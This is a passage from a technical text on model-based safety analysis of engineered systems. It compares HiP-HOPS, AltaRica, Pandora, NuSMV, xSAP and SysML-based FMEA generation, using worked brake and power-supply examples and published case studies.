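$$(A \lor (B \land C)) \land (A \lor B \lor (C \land D)) = A \lor (B \land C),$$

so the table would gain an entry stating that B and C together cause both failures. The brake-by-wire model does this with an extra component called "vehicle dynamics", which represents no physical part and takes the behaviour of the brakes as its inputs. Walker and colleagues rate one locked front wheel as uncritical, because three wheels remain unaffected. They rate two wheels locking simultaneously on the same side as very critical, because the car swerves and the driver has little chance to react. If the order of the failures is ignored, two locked left wheels have five minimal cut sets: a bus failure alone, and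 four pairs that each take one faulty sensor or actuator from either wheel. Someone still had to decide that two locked wheels deserved a top event of their own.

### Attaching failure rates

The cut sets don't depend on any numbers. If the annotations include failure rates, the program adds them to the fault tree. HiP-HOPS accepts constant failure and repair rates as well as distributions in which the rate changes with age.

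The same rate can lead to very different probabilities, depending on how soon anyone notices the failure. Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, in *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis*, give formulas for two common cases. For a component with failure rate $\lambda$ and repair rate $\mu$ whose failures are noticed at once, the probability of finding it out of order at time $t$ is

$$q(t) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}\left(1 - e^{-(\lambda + \mu)t}\right).$$

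For a component whose failures stay hidden until a test at intervals of $\tau$, the average probability is

$$q = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\lambda\tau} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

Suppose an ultrasonic sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the vehicle reports the fault immediately and a repair takes eight hours, the probability that the sensor is out of order is about 0.00008. If the fault stays hidden until an annual inspection, the probability is about 0.043, more than 500 times as high.

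If the events are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives $Q_k$ for each of the $m$ cut sets, and the usual estimate for the top event is

$$Q_T = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{m}(1 - Q_k).$$

With invented probabilities of 0.001 each for P, F and B and 0.01 each for D and U, {D, U} has a probability of 0.0001, and the total for missing braking is about 0.0031. The probability of losing both sensor reports is about 0.0011, nearly all of it from the power supply. An engineer who overlooked the shared supply would give each sensor channel a failure probability of about 0.011 and multiply the two to get 0.00012, which is too low by a factor of nine.

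The estimate can be too high when an event belongs to more than one minimal cut set. No event does in the braking example, but one does in a boiler analysed by Jahanian and colleagues. The boiler's protection system shuts off the gas if two of three level transmitters report too little water. Its program first corrects all three readings for pressure, normally using a single pressure transmitter. If that transmitter reads too high without anyone noticing, the system can miss a low water level even though the level transmitters work. The published list has three rows for this case, one for each pair of working level transmitters. Each row has a probability of 0.000437, and together they make up almost all of the published total of 0.00131.

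But all three rows contain the same pressure transmitter, and the probability that it reads too high is only about 0.00044. The total should therefore be about a third of the published figure. Jahanian and colleagues' formula corrects for an event that all the cut sets share, but not for one that only some of them share. They got the same result from a commercial program, FaultTree+, but they say it uses the same approximation, so the agreement is little evidence that the result is accurate. The error is on the cautious side, but it hides the more useful finding that a system with three level transmitters depends on one pressure transmitter.

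HiP-HOPS can also combine the probability of a system failure with a severity that the engineer assigns, as in criticality analysis. Walker and colleagues restrict these calculations to hardware. In the braking example, the engineer could therefore assign a rate to a cracked camera lens but not to a neural network's misses.

### Running the analysis again

Suppose the designers react to the cut set {P} by giving each sensor its own power supply, P1 for the camera detector and P2 for the ultrasonic sensor. They copy the supply in the model and redraw one connection. All the expressions stay as they were. The new run gives

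$$(D \lor P_1) \land (U \lor P_2),$$

which has four minimal cut sets: {D, U}, {D, P2}, {P1, U} and {P1, P2}. The single point of failure is gone, and with the same invented probabilities the chance of losing both reports falls from 0.0011 to 0.00012. Every row for a sensor or a supply has changed, but nobody had to edit the table.

Now suppose an engineer changes the fusion unit's software so that it brakes only if both sensors report an obstacle. The connections stay the same, but one missing report is now enough to prevent braking, so the annotation must become `F OR Omission-camera OR Omission-ultrasonic`. If the engineer forgets to update it, the program returns the old table without warning. Rerunning the analysis picks up changes in the architecture automatically, but it picks up changes in a component's behaviour only if someone revises the annotation. In the 2005 paper, Papadopoulos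 and colleagues say an engineer can reuse an annotation unless the function differs in its inputs, its outputs or what it does with its inputs.

Their example is a function X with one input, I, and one output, O. It begins with two lines:

```
Omission-O   = OmissionX OR Omission-I
Commission-O = CommissionX OR Commission-I
```

The first analysis shows that an unwanted output from X would be catastrophic, while a missing one would be harmless. The designers therefore add a monitor that silences X when it detects an unwanted output. This removes the second line and changes the first to `OmissionX OR Omission-I OR Commission-I`.

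This revision is slightly too optimistic because the new line assumes that the monitor always works. If the monitor fails, the unwanted output can still occur. With M standing for that failure, the line would be `Commission-O = M AND (CommissionX OR Commission-I)`. The catastrophic outcome would then need two failures instead of one, which is an improvement, but it would still be possible. The monitor also silences X after an internal fault, so `CommissionX` arguably belongs among the causes of the omission.

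Papadopoulos and colleagues derived two design rules from several rounds of this kind on a steer-by-wire prototype at Volvo. If omission of a function is harmless but its other failures are not, designers should make the function stop producing output when it fails. If all its failures are catastrophic, they should give it a fault-tolerant architecture, such as one with backup units.

### How much engineers can reuse

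Annotations are harder to reuse between projects than between versions of one design. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect reuse between projects to work for sensors, valves and other parts that have few ports and do the same simple job everywhere. Engineers will generally have to annotate a programmable component again for each application, because its failure logic depends on the program.

One exception is the controller of a time-triggered network, in which every unit sends at fixed times. The controller converts late, early and unwanted messages from its host computer into omissions, and only wrong values get through undetected. This holds whatever the host is computing, so one annotation can serve many systems. The annotation comes from the published specification, however, and Papadopoulos and colleagues insist that somebody verify it on the actual controller first.

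Another solution is to derive the failure logic from the program itself. Jahanian and colleagues did this for the boiler's protection program, which came from a power plant project and had over 2,170 function blocks. Their tool starts from an undesired output value, traces it back through the blocks and exports the causes it finds to HiP-HOPS. This replaces a large amount of hand annotation, but the method assumes that the program is correct, so it finds only the effects of wrong inputs.

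There is little evidence on the overall effort. The Volvo models had hundreds of components, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the first annotation was "far from trivial" and that reuse brought substantial savings later. They do not report the hours involved. The University of Hull's *BIOLOGIC*, a 2021 submission to the British assessment of university research, quotes a vendor of HiP-HOPS software on the productivity its customers gained from libraries and automation, but acknowledges that users find the benefits hard to quantify.

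### Speed

The developers report short running times. According to Walker and colleagues, analysing a system with hundreds of components typically takes "only seconds" once its annotations are complete. Papadopoulos and colleagues later say that HiP-HOPS can usually analyse complex models with thousands of failure modes in a few seconds. Neither paper reports a timed trial to support its figure, and neither figure includes the time to write the annotations or read the results. The Volvo study produced tens of thousands of cut sets, more than anyone would read one by one.

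A design search by Papadopoulos and colleagues gives some indirect support, because it depends on running the analysis repeatedly. They studied the fuel system of a cargo ship, which can drift aground if that system fails, and allowed up to two spares for each of nine components, giving $3^9 = 19{,}683$ possible designs. A designer working by hand compared 12 of them and chose one with a cost of 45,000 and an unavailability (the share of time out of service) of 3 in a million. An automatic search that used HiP-HOPS to evaluate candidates found one that cost 43,000.

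The cheaper design had an unavailability of 9.7 in a million, about three times that of the more expensive one. It was chosen because a cost-benefit calculation on the search results weighed the price of the parts against the expected cost of losing the ship. In a second search, with three versions of each component, the chosen design cost 41,529 and had an unavailability of 11.7 in a million.

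## Models with states, injected faults and order of events

The expressions that HiP-HOPS combines record which failures have occurred, but not in what order. This causes trouble with standby units. Walker and colleagues describe a system with a primary component, a standby, and a switch that activates the standby when the primary fails. The obstacle-braking system could have the same arrangement for its power, with a reserve battery that takes over from the main supply. Let P stand for a failed main supply, as before, S for a failed switch and R for a failed reserve. With only AND and OR, an engineer would write:

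```
Omission-power = P AND (S OR R)
```

The minimal cut sets are {P, S} and {P, R}. If the switch fails first, the reserve never starts, and both sensors lose power as soon as the main supply fails. If the main supply fails first, the reserve is already running when the switch fails, so the sensors keep power. The formula counts both cases as a loss of power. When P and S have the same constant failure rate, the two orders are equally likely, so the formula gives {P, S} twice its correct probability.

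The error here is on the cautious side. But the late switch failure is harmless only until a mechanic repairs the main supply, and the formula cannot represent that repair.

An engineer can account for the order of events by describing the system as a set of states that events change, as AltaRica does. The engineer can also add operators for order to the formulas, as in Pandora, an extension of HiP-HOPS.

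### States and events in AltaRica

A model in AltaRica 3.0 is a guarded transition system, which Prosvirnova and Rauzy, in *AltaRica 3.0 project*, define as a collection of five things, $\langle V, E, T, A, \iota \rangle$:

- $V$ is the set of variables. State variables keep their value until an event changes them, while flow variables describe what passes between components.
- $E$ is the set of events, most of which are failures.
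- $T$ is the set of transitions. Each has the form $\text{event} : \text{guard} \to \text{action}$. The event can occur only when the guard is true, and the action then updates the state variables.
- $A$ is the assertion, which computes the flow variables afresh after every event.
- $\iota$ gives the initial values.

The backed-up power supply might look like this:

```
domain State {STANDBY, WORKING, FAILED}
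class BackedUpSupply
  State main (init = WORKING);
  State changeover (init = WORKING);
  State reserve (init = STANDBY);
  Boolean power (reset = false);
  event P (delay = exponential(0.0001));
  event S (delay = exponential(0.0001));
  event R (delay = exponential(0.0001));
  transition
    P: main == WORKING -> {
         main := FAILED;
         if changeover == WORKING then reserve := WORKING; }
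    S: changeover == WORKING -> changeover := FAILED;
    R: reserve == WORKING -> reserve := FAILED;
  assertion
    power := main == WORKING or reserve == WORKING;
end
```

When P occurs, the action marks the main supply as failed and starts the reserve if the switch still works. If S occurred earlier, the reserve stays on standby. The guard on R prevents the reserve from failing while it is idle. This is the engineer's assumption, and it may be too optimistic for a battery. The model does not contain the word "omission". The program uses the assertion, which defines when there is power, to work out when there is none.

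Prosvirnova, Batteux and colleagues (2013), in *The AltaRica 3.0 Project for Model-Based Safety Assessment*, explain that the original version of AltaRica computed flows by solving constraints, which took too much computing for industrial models. Its successor, AltaRica Data-Flow, computes flows in a fixed order, which is fast but makes loops and two-way flows awkward to model. In AltaRica 3.0 an engineer can declare that the flows on both sides of an open valve are equal, whichever way the fluid is moving. This should make leaks and short circuits easier to model.

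If some flows depend only on each other, AltaRica 3.0 gives them default values and checks the result against the assertion. In the loop from the previous section, the fusion unit's command and the brake's reply each depend on the other. If both signals default to "false", the model starts with no command although nothing has failed, so the deadlock is visible immediately. The assertion also holds if both default to "true", but the deadlock is then hidden.

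### Compiling states into a fault tree

Some regulators still require fault trees, and programs analyse Boolean formulas much faster than models with states. Prosvirnova and Rauzy therefore wrote an algorithm that compiles a guarded transition system into a fault tree:

1. Split the model into parts whose transitions do not depend on one another, and set aside the assertions that only connect the parts.
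2. Work out every state that each part can reach.
3. Turn the states of each part into Boolean formulas.
4. Turn the connecting assertions into formulas as well, and join everything up.

The split saves most of the work. In the original obstacle-braking system, each of the five components either works or has failed. Together they have $2^5 = 32$ states, but five separate parts have only ten between them. The backed-up supply can't be split in this way because the action of P depends on the switch. It has seven reachable states:

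| Events so far | Main supply | Switch | Reserve | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Working | Working | Standby | Yes |
| P | Failed | Working | Working | Yes |
| S | Working | Failed | Standby | Yes |
| P, then S | Failed | Failed | Working | Yes |
| S, then P | Failed | Failed | Standby | No |
| P, then R | Failed | Working | Failed | No |
| P, then R and S in either order | Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

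In step 3, the compiler describes each state by the events that have occurred and those that have not. "S, then P" becomes $P \land S \land \lnot R$. But "P, then S" becomes exactly the same formula, although the sensors still have power in that state. Joining the three states without power gives

$$(P \land S \land \lnot R) \lor (P \land R \land \lnot S) \lor (P \land R \land S) = P \land (S \lor R),$$

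which is the formula that the engineer could have written by hand. The model had the order right, and the compiler threw it away. Prosvirnova and Rauzy say so openly, using a pair of pumps as their example. They add that nothing is lost when order has no influence on the outcome, and that many real models are close to this case.

An engineer who needs the order of events has to analyse the states directly, and the number of states grows quickly. In *Safety Assessment of an Electrical System with AltaRica 3.0*, Mortada, Prosvirnova and Rauzy model a busbar with nine components around it. Either of two lines can supply it from the grid, and a diesel generator is the backup. Their simplest version ignores standby behaviour and repair, and compiles into 20 minimal cut sets, two with two events each and 18 with three. They then model a fire that destroys both transformers by adding one event tied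 to the two existing transformer failures, which produces two more cut sets.

They then added repairs, standby states and circuit breakers that may fail to open or close. From this version they generated a Markov chain, a model that lists every state and the rate of each transition between states. The chain has 7,270 states and 24,679 transitions for nine components.

### Order without states: Pandora

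Pandora keeps the formulas of HiP-HOPS and adds three operators:

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND | $X < Y$ | Both occur, X before Y |
| Simultaneous-AND | $X \mathbin{\&} Y$ | Both occur at the same time |
| Priority-OR | $X \mid Y$ | X occurs, and Y has not occurred before or together with it |

The first two split an ordinary AND into three cases that cannot overlap:

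$$X \land Y = (X < Y) \lor (X \mathbin{\&} Y) \lor (Y < X)$$

For the backed-up supply, the switch failure now counts only if it comes before the failure of the main supply or together with it:

$$P \land \big(R \lor (S < P) \lor (S \mathbin{\&} P)\big) = (P \land R) \lor (S < P) \lor (S \mathbin{\&} P)$$

The P outside the brackets disappears from two of the terms because $S < P$ already includes it. The results are minimal cut sequences instead of minimal cut sets, so the FMEA table has an extra column for the order of events, and it has no rows for harmless sequences.

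Older methods treated "S before P" as a single event, with the order recorded only in its name. Walker and colleagues object that the program then can't use the order, so it would accept a combination that requires both "X before Y" and "Y before X". Pandora reduces that combination to "false". It also finds contradictions in longer chains, such as X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X.

In the brake-by-wire model of the previous section, order changes the severity of a failure as well as its probability. A failed actuator or speed sensor locks one wheel, and a failed data bus locks them all at once. For the two left wheels, Walker and colleagues distinguish four effects:

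| What fails first | What fails later | Effect | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front actuator or sensor | Nothing | Front wheel locks | Not critical |
| Front actuator or sensor | Rear actuator or sensor, or the bus | Front wheel locks, then rear | Relatively critical: the car may veer into oncoming traffic |
| Rear actuator or sensor | Front actuator or sensor, or the bus | Rear wheel locks, then front | Limited: the other rear wheel keeps its grip |
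| Bus | Nothing further needed | Both wheels lock together | Very critical: sudden swerve, little chance to compensate |

A front sensor failure followed by a rear sensor failure is therefore worse than the same two failures in the opposite order. An ordinary cut set, {front sensor, rear sensor}, represents both orders.

The published table lists a bus failure by itself as enough for both wheels to lock together, but that is true only if the bus fails first. After a front-wheel failure, a bus failure belongs to the less severe sequence, which has its own row in the table.

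Pandora also records only the order of events, not the time between them. If the rear wheel locks a hundredth of a second after the front one, Pandora treats the sequence as "front, then rear", but the driver would experience both as simultaneous. Two independent parts almost never fail at exactly the same instant, so in practice simultaneous failures come from shared causes such as the bus. The number of possible orders, counting ties, grows even faster than the number of combinations, from three for two events to 541 for five.

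### Searching the states with a model checker

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach and tests whether a property always holds. If the property doesn't hold, the checker returns a sequence of events that violates it. To find cut sets, the engineer specifies the property "this system failure never occurs" and has the checker collect every set of failures that violates it.

AltaRica's best-known industrial tool, OCAS from Dassault Aviation, had a more limited search. Dassault used OCAS to certify the flight controls of its Falcon 7X jet, but the sequence generator looks only for chains of up to nine events and often has to stop well before that. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2014), in *Safety Assessment of AltaRica models via Symbolic Model Checking*, translated AltaRica Data-Flow into an input language of the model checker NuSMV and proved that the translation preserves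 a model's behaviour. They then gave both programs four industrial models, three of an aircraft's electrical supply and one of an aircraft's brakes, on a laptop with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| Model | Components | Reachable states | OCAS: deepest search completed | NuSMV: complete search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical 1 | 41 | $1.5 \times 10^5$ | 9 events, 2.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Electrical 2 | 44 | $2.7 \times 10^5$ | 7 events, 653.7 s | 94.7 s |
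| Electrical 3 | 51 | $2.0 \times 10^7$ | 6 events, 97.7 s | 95.6 s |
| Brakes | 135 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 3 events, 16.4 s | 22.4 s |

OCAS ran out of time when searching one event deeper on every model except the smallest, so it produced no results for brake failures that need four events. The developers of the translation ran the comparison and left OCAS on its default settings, so a Dassault engineer might have got somewhat better results. Different settings seem unlikely to make up the difference on the brake model, though.

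The brake model has about $10^{18}$ times as many states as the third electrical model, yet NuSMV finished it in a quarter of the time. NuSMV describes large sets of states with formulas instead of visiting them one by one, so the number of states is a poor guide to the running time. The search method made more difference. With another of NuSMV's methods, the brake model took 772 seconds.

Dassault had not fully documented the meaning of its extensions to AltaRica, so Bozzano and colleagues had to work it out for the translation by replaying NuSMV's event sequences in OCAS. In a few cases, users had found the behaviour of OCAS misleading.

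### Injecting faults into a nominal model

Safety engineers normally build AltaRica models for their own analysis. Fault injection tools such as xSAP start from a nominal model, which may already exist. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes how the engineer chooses a fault, such as "stuck at a value", from a library, and xSAP automatically extends the model so that the fault can occur. A model checker then computes the fault's consequences.

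In the obstacle-braking system, the nominal model of the fusion unit would be one line, `command := camera or ultrasonic`. Injecting D holds `camera` at "false", and the program finds that the unit still issues the command as long as the ultrasonic sensor reports an obstacle. If a designer changes `or` to `and`, the next run will show that D alone prevents braking. The program works out the propagation from the model on each run, so it can't go out of date the way an engineer's HiP-HOPS annotation can.

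FBK, the Italian research institute that develops xSAP, also lists analyses that do not assume that more failures always make things worse. Such an analysis can handle a case where a valve sticks closed and stops an unwanted flow.

Engineers can also use xSAP from within a design tool. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (2020) describes a modelling environment where the engineer draws a component's normal states and adds an error state in which, for example, the component's energy output is stuck at zero. The environment then calls xSAP to generate the fault tree or FMEA table.

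The Safety Annex, described by Stewart, Liu and colleagues in *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (2021), does something similar for AADL. It is built on contracts, which state what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, a brake pedal sensor guarantees that its electrical signal matches the pedal's position. If an injected fault holds the signal at zero, the brake controller acts as if the pilot were not pressing the pedal, which violates the requirement that pressing the pedal produces brake pressure. In EMV2, an engineer would have to write how the error passes through the sensor, the controller and the valve.

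Engineers still have to write some propagation by hand. If an explosion in one compartment would destroy two hydraulic pumps, the engineer must declare the link, because no fluid or signal passes between the pumps. The same applies to the splash of mud on the two obstacle sensors.

Because the annex works with actual values, it can also represent a component that sends different values to different receivers. Stewart and colleagues tested this with four units that exchange identification numbers. A single round of exchange fails if one unit sends inconsistent numbers. With a second round, in which every unit repeats what it received, the healthy units agreed when one unit was faulty but not when two were. This matches the known theory, which requires $3f + 1$ units to tolerate $f$ such faults. Labels such as "omission" or "wrong value" don't contain enough detail to find this limit.

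### The wheel brake study

*Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015), a joint study by FBK and Boeing, is the most detailed published test of fault injection. It uses an example from an aerospace industry document about a fictional airliner with eight braked wheels. A "green" hydraulic circuit normally supplies the brakes. If its pressure drops, a selector valve switches to a "blue" circuit, whose last reserve is an accumulator, a store of pressurised fluid. The document describes four designs of this system, and the study added a fifth.

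The final design has 169 components, including subsystems. The engineers defined 33 kinds of failure, which xSAP turned into 261 individual faults. They had to write little code to do this. For example, one line describes the normal behaviour of a meter valve, which passes on the incoming pressure if there is a command and otherwise gives zero. A few more lines declare that the valve can fail closed, with a probability of 3.25 in a million.

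The study started 3,150 fault tree computations, varying the design, the requirement, the set of faults and the maximum order. Of these, 3,089 finished and 61 exceeded the ten-hour limit. Trees with dozens of cut sets took seconds, while those with thousands took minutes or hours.

Stewart and colleagues later rebuilt the same system in AADL and call their version functionally and structurally equivalent. It also has 169 components and 33 kinds of fault. The number of minimal cut sets of each order nevertheless differs enormously:

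| System failure | Tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wheel brakes | xSAP | 0 | 6 | 627 | 629 | Timed out |
| | Safety Annex | 7 | 0 | 0 | 256 | 57,600 |
| Braking lost on the left side only | xSAP | 2 | 2 | 203 | 46,287 | Timed out |
| | Safety Annex | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All wheels brake unintentionally and lock | xSAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Safety Annex | 182 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
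| All wheels brake unintentionally | xSAP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8,729 |
| | Safety Annex | 8 | 3,665 | 28,694 | 883,981 | Out of memory |
| One wheel brakes unintentionally | xSAP | 9 | 12 | 2,596 | 0 | 0 |
| | Safety Annex | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Analysis with xSAP found no combination of up to five faults that makes all the wheels lock unintentionally, while analysis with the Safety Annex found 182 single faults that do. An engineer would leave the design alone after the first result but would have to start again after the second.

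Part of the explanation is probably that the Safety Annex works through the system layer by layer. It proves each requirement from the contracts of the layer below, so a fault may count as soon as it breaks a contract that the proof relies on, even if the brakes would still behave safely. Bozzano and colleagues also tried a contract-based method, which took only a few minutes but, as they had expected, gave more cut sets than the direct search. The two models also contain different faults. Stewart and colleagues count 141 individual faults in theirs, which cannot yield 182 different single failures, so either the two figures come from different versions or one of them is wrong.

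The xSAP zeros also need caution. For unintended locking, the search with no limit on the number of faults timed out, so larger combinations may exist. The model simplifies the hydraulics too: fluid flows in only one direction, pressure takes whole values from 0 to 10, the accumulator never runs empty, and everything except the wheels reacts instantly. It therefore cannot represent failures that depend on a slow loss of pressure.

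The study found a design flaw in the second and third designs, where the accumulator sits downstream of the selector valve and a fault in it can apply the brakes unintentionally. The industry document reports this flaw only for the third design, but the model checker found it in the second, before the point where the document's fictional designers compare costs. Boeing's engineers and their colleagues at FBK also noticed that the document leaves out a lot of information as background knowledge, which they had to get from brake experts before they could complete the model.

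### What the e-bike engineers learned

Simulation is a less thorough way to inject faults than model checking, because each run covers one scenario. But engineers can use it on models with motors, currents and continuous speeds, which are difficult for a model checker. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, tried it on the motor controller of an electric bicycle. They used Simulink Fault Analyzer, a commercial tool that adds faults to signals in a Simulink model and switches them on at a set time or under a set condition.

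The researchers started with 15 faults in the speed sensor, the motor position sensor and the controller. The engineer who had designed the controller scored each fault for plausibility, frequency and severity, and the researchers dropped two as unrealistic. The engineer then checked their models of the other 13 and found that seven were accurate and six needed small corrections.

Before seeing any results, the engineer predicted the effect of each fault. Eight predictions were right. The other five were wrong or incomplete:

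| Fault | Prediction | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy position sensor | Very high currents, then the motor stops | The simulation aborts with an error |
| Position sensor stuck at one value | The motor stops and stays still | Speed oscillates; abrupt recovery when the fault clears |
| Noisy controller output | Large swings in the currents | Constant but slight swings |
| Amplified controller output | Needless acceleration | Marked oscillations, then normal behaviour |
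| Constant controller output | Steady acceleration | Alternating very high and very low speeds |

Noise in the position sensor was the most instructive fault. The motor's position is a number from 1 to 6, but the noise produced a 0, which the model of the power inverter could not handle. The simulation therefore exposed a bug in the model but did not show how the bicycle would respond. According to Bombarda and colleagues, the system should ideally have slowed down and stopped.

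With a constant controller output, the bicycle reached about 40 km/h, well above the legal limit of 25 km/h, and then braked at about 2 m/s² without any command from the rider. This happened partly because the fault was defined to switch on when the speed exceeded a threshold and off again when the speed fell, so the controller repeatedly regained control. The tool has a setting that keeps a fault active and would have prevented this alternation, but the researchers at first overlooked it.

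The exercise also made the engineer think of faults that nobody had considered, such as battery degradation and inverter failures. For the noisy speed sensor, the engineer proposed a backup sensor that takes over when the noise exceeds a limit, and this worked in simulation. The backup sensor is another standby unit, and a noise detector acts as its switch.

The evidence comes from one model and one expert, who is also an author of the paper. It shows that predictions and simulations often disagree, but nobody tested sensor faults on a real bicycle to find out which was right. The tool also could not activate two faults on the same signal, and applying the same electrical noise to several cables required changes to the model.

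### Written or computed propagation

The e-bike model took about 100 hours to develop. Bombarda and colleagues estimate the effort of designing the faults at six months, largely because they first had to learn how motors and batteries work. Anyone writing annotations for the same bicycle would also need that knowledge, so the six months do not prove that injection itself is laborious. Injection removes the need to write propagation rules, and it saves the most work when a suitable nominal model already exists.

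Sharvia and Papadopoulos, in *Integrating Model Checking with HiP-HOPS in Model-Based Safety Analysis*, agree with Lisagor that behavioural models tend to become available late. HiP-HOPS can work from an early sketch, and its fault trees follow the structure of the system. A model checker typically produces a flat list of cut sets under one OR gate, which makes it hard to see how a failure spread, but it can handle repairs, temporary faults and the order of events, as long as the computation finishes.

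Computed propagation has a clear advantage in fidelity where the nominal model is detailed and correct. Few engineers would have predicted the e-bike's oscillations, let alone written them as an expression with AND and OR. However, the two conflicting sets of wheel brake figures are a reason not to trust a result just because it was computed.

Sharvia and Papadopoulos suggest using both approaches in turn. Engineers improve an early design with HiP-HOPS, build a state machine from the resulting FMEA, and use NuSMV to check whether it meets the safety requirements. This order is sensible, but the check is not fully independent because it relies on the same annotations as the FMEA. If a failure is missing from the annotations, it will also be missing from the FMEA and the state machine, so NuSMV will verify a system in which that failure cannot happen.

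Stewart and colleagues want system designers and safety engineers to work from a single model, so that the analysis always matches the design. A shared model carries the same risk, because a wrong assumption by the designers goes straight into the safety analysis. The draft guidance for civil aircraft that they reviewed allows a separate safety model.

Using two methods won't expose a mistake that both start from. An engineer who forgets that the ultrasonic sensor can't back up the camera on a fast road might write `Omission-camera AND Omission-ultrasonic` in HiP-HOPS, and a colleague might write `command := camera or ultrasonic` in a nominal model without distances. Both tools would report that the vehicle can lose its camera and still brake. The e-bike team had a better safeguard because the engineer's predictions came from knowledge of motors, not from the model, so the inverter bug showed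 up as a disagreement.

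## Tables generated from SysML models and drafted by language models

Many companies already describe their systems in SysML (Systems Modeling Language), a general-purpose notation for requirements, structure and behaviour. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, maintains it. Several programs produce FMEA tables from SysML models, so engineers don't have to model the system again in a specialised safety tool.

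Vendors and researchers use "generating" an FMEA to mean three different operations. A program can copy failure data that an engineer typed into the model, compute effects from rules for how failures spread, or have a language model propose failure modes and effects. The resulting spreadsheets look alike, but a design change affects them differently. Suppose each obstacle sensor gets its own power supply. A copied table still lists "no braking" as the effect of a failed supply until somebody retypes the entry. A computed table shows on the next run that a failed supply now prevents braking only together with a failure in the other channel. A language model writes a new entry, which may or may not reflect the change.

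### Four diagrams

FMEA generators mainly use four kinds of SysML diagram. A "block" in SysML is a type of component.

| Diagram | In the obstacle-braking system | What a generator takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Block definition | The system consists of a power supply, two sensors, a fusion unit and a brake | The list of components |
| Internal block | The power supply feeds both sensors, and both report to the fusion unit | The routes along which failures can spread |
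| State machine | The camera detector changes from "working" to "failed" when D occurs | Failure modes and their triggers |
| Activity | Detect the obstacle, combine the reports, command the brake | The functions that a failure can disturb, and their order |

Designers normally draw only intended behaviour, so a safety engineer has to add the "failed" state. SysML has no element for a failure mode. Engineers therefore extend it with a profile, a set of extra labels and data fields for model elements.

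### Copying failure data out of a model

*FMEA Representation in MBSE for Aerospace Systems* (Koundinya, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of copying the table's contents from the model. (MBSE is model-based systems engineering.) Its example is an aircraft engine fan modelled in Capella, an open-source tool whose language resembles SysML. The engineer draws a state machine for each component and marks every failure mode with a field called `IsFailureMode`. The trigger of the transition into that state gives the cause. Text fields hold the effects on the component, the system and the engine, and other fields hold the three scores and the recommended action.

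A Python script finds the marked states, copies their fields into an Excel sheet and multiplies the scores to get the risk priority number, the only entry it calculates. In the sample output, which uses invented scores, a cracked fan blade gets 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 and the loss of a whole blade gets 10 × 2 × 5 = 100. The table lists severe crack propagation as a cause of blade loss only because an engineer typed it there. The engineers also drew exchanges between components to show how failures spread, but the script takes the effects from the text fields, so redrawing an exchange would not change them.

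Copying keeps the failure data next to the design and saves retyping, but Shefa and Topcu rate embedding failure data in diagrams by hand as the most labour-intensive of the four ways they found to join safety analysis and system models. Commercial tools also copy failure data. For example, Ansys' product documentation page *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* describes a worksheet that opens already filled with the failure modes, failure rates and cause-effect links from the SysML model.

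Engineers can also link copied rows across levels of a design. Pepper, Arifin and colleagues do this for a car's brakes in *Systematic Risk Analysis* (2025). A failure mode of a subsystem becomes a cause one level up, and its local effect becomes the failure mode there. In the obstacle-braking system, "fusion unit sends no command" would become the cause of "no brake command" in the table for the whole system. An engineer makes each link, so the program can only trace chains that engineers have already linked.

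Pepper and colleagues treat a risk priority number of 80 as high, so they add gear downshifting as another way to slow the car. Their scores only go up to 4 for severity and 5 each for occurrence and detection, so the maximum is 100. The headlight example uses scales from 1 to 10, so its maximum is 1,000 and 80 would be unremarkable. Copying a score from one company's model into another's can therefore badly misrepresent the risk.

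### Computing effects through AltaRica

*Creation of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses from SysML* (Hecht, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) uses all four diagrams and does the analysis in AltaRica, the language of states and events. Engineers can draw the SysML model in any tool. The example system has a sensor, a processor and an actuator. A predecessor, *Automated Generation of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis from SysML Models* (Hecht, Dimpfl and Pinchak, 2014), used a satellite and a user on the ground as its example.

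The diagrams contain most of what an AltaRica model needs. A block can become a class, its ports can become flow variables, and its state machine can supply the events and transitions. The activity diagram describes how inputs turn into outputs, which is the job of the assertion. An invented translation of the camera detector, for a scene with an obstacle in view, might be:

```
class CameraDetector                        // block definition diagram
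  Boolean working (init = true);            // state machine
  Boolean power, report (reset = false);    // ports
  event D;                                  // state machine
  transition
    D: working -> working := false;         // state machine
  assertion
    report := working and power;            // activity diagram
end
```

The internal block diagram supplies the lines that join the classes, such as `fusion.camera := camera.report`. To fill in a row, the program triggers one event in the healthy system and compares the outputs. After P, both sensor reports and the command disappear. The program therefore derives "no braking" as an effect of P without anyone entering it.

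This works only if the diagrams are precise enough to execute. SysML lets an engineer label a transition with an informal condition such as "if the image is poor", which a program cannot evaluate. An example with three components gives little idea of how much rewriting an ordinary industrial model would need.

### Writing out every path

Hecht and Baum (2019), in *Failure Propagation Modeling in FMEAs for Reliability, Safety, and Cybersecurity using SysML*, do without AltaRica. Their program, developed at the Aerospace Corporation in California, is a plug-in for Cameo Systems Modeler, a commercial SysML tool. It needs only the two structural diagrams, which the engineer prepares in four steps:

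1. List the component types and the components in a block definition diagram.
2. Inside each type, draw the failure modes as ports, and link each incoming failure mode to the outgoing ones it can turn into.
3. Connect the components in an internal block diagram of the system.
4. Link the outgoing failure modes of each component to the incoming ones of its neighbours.

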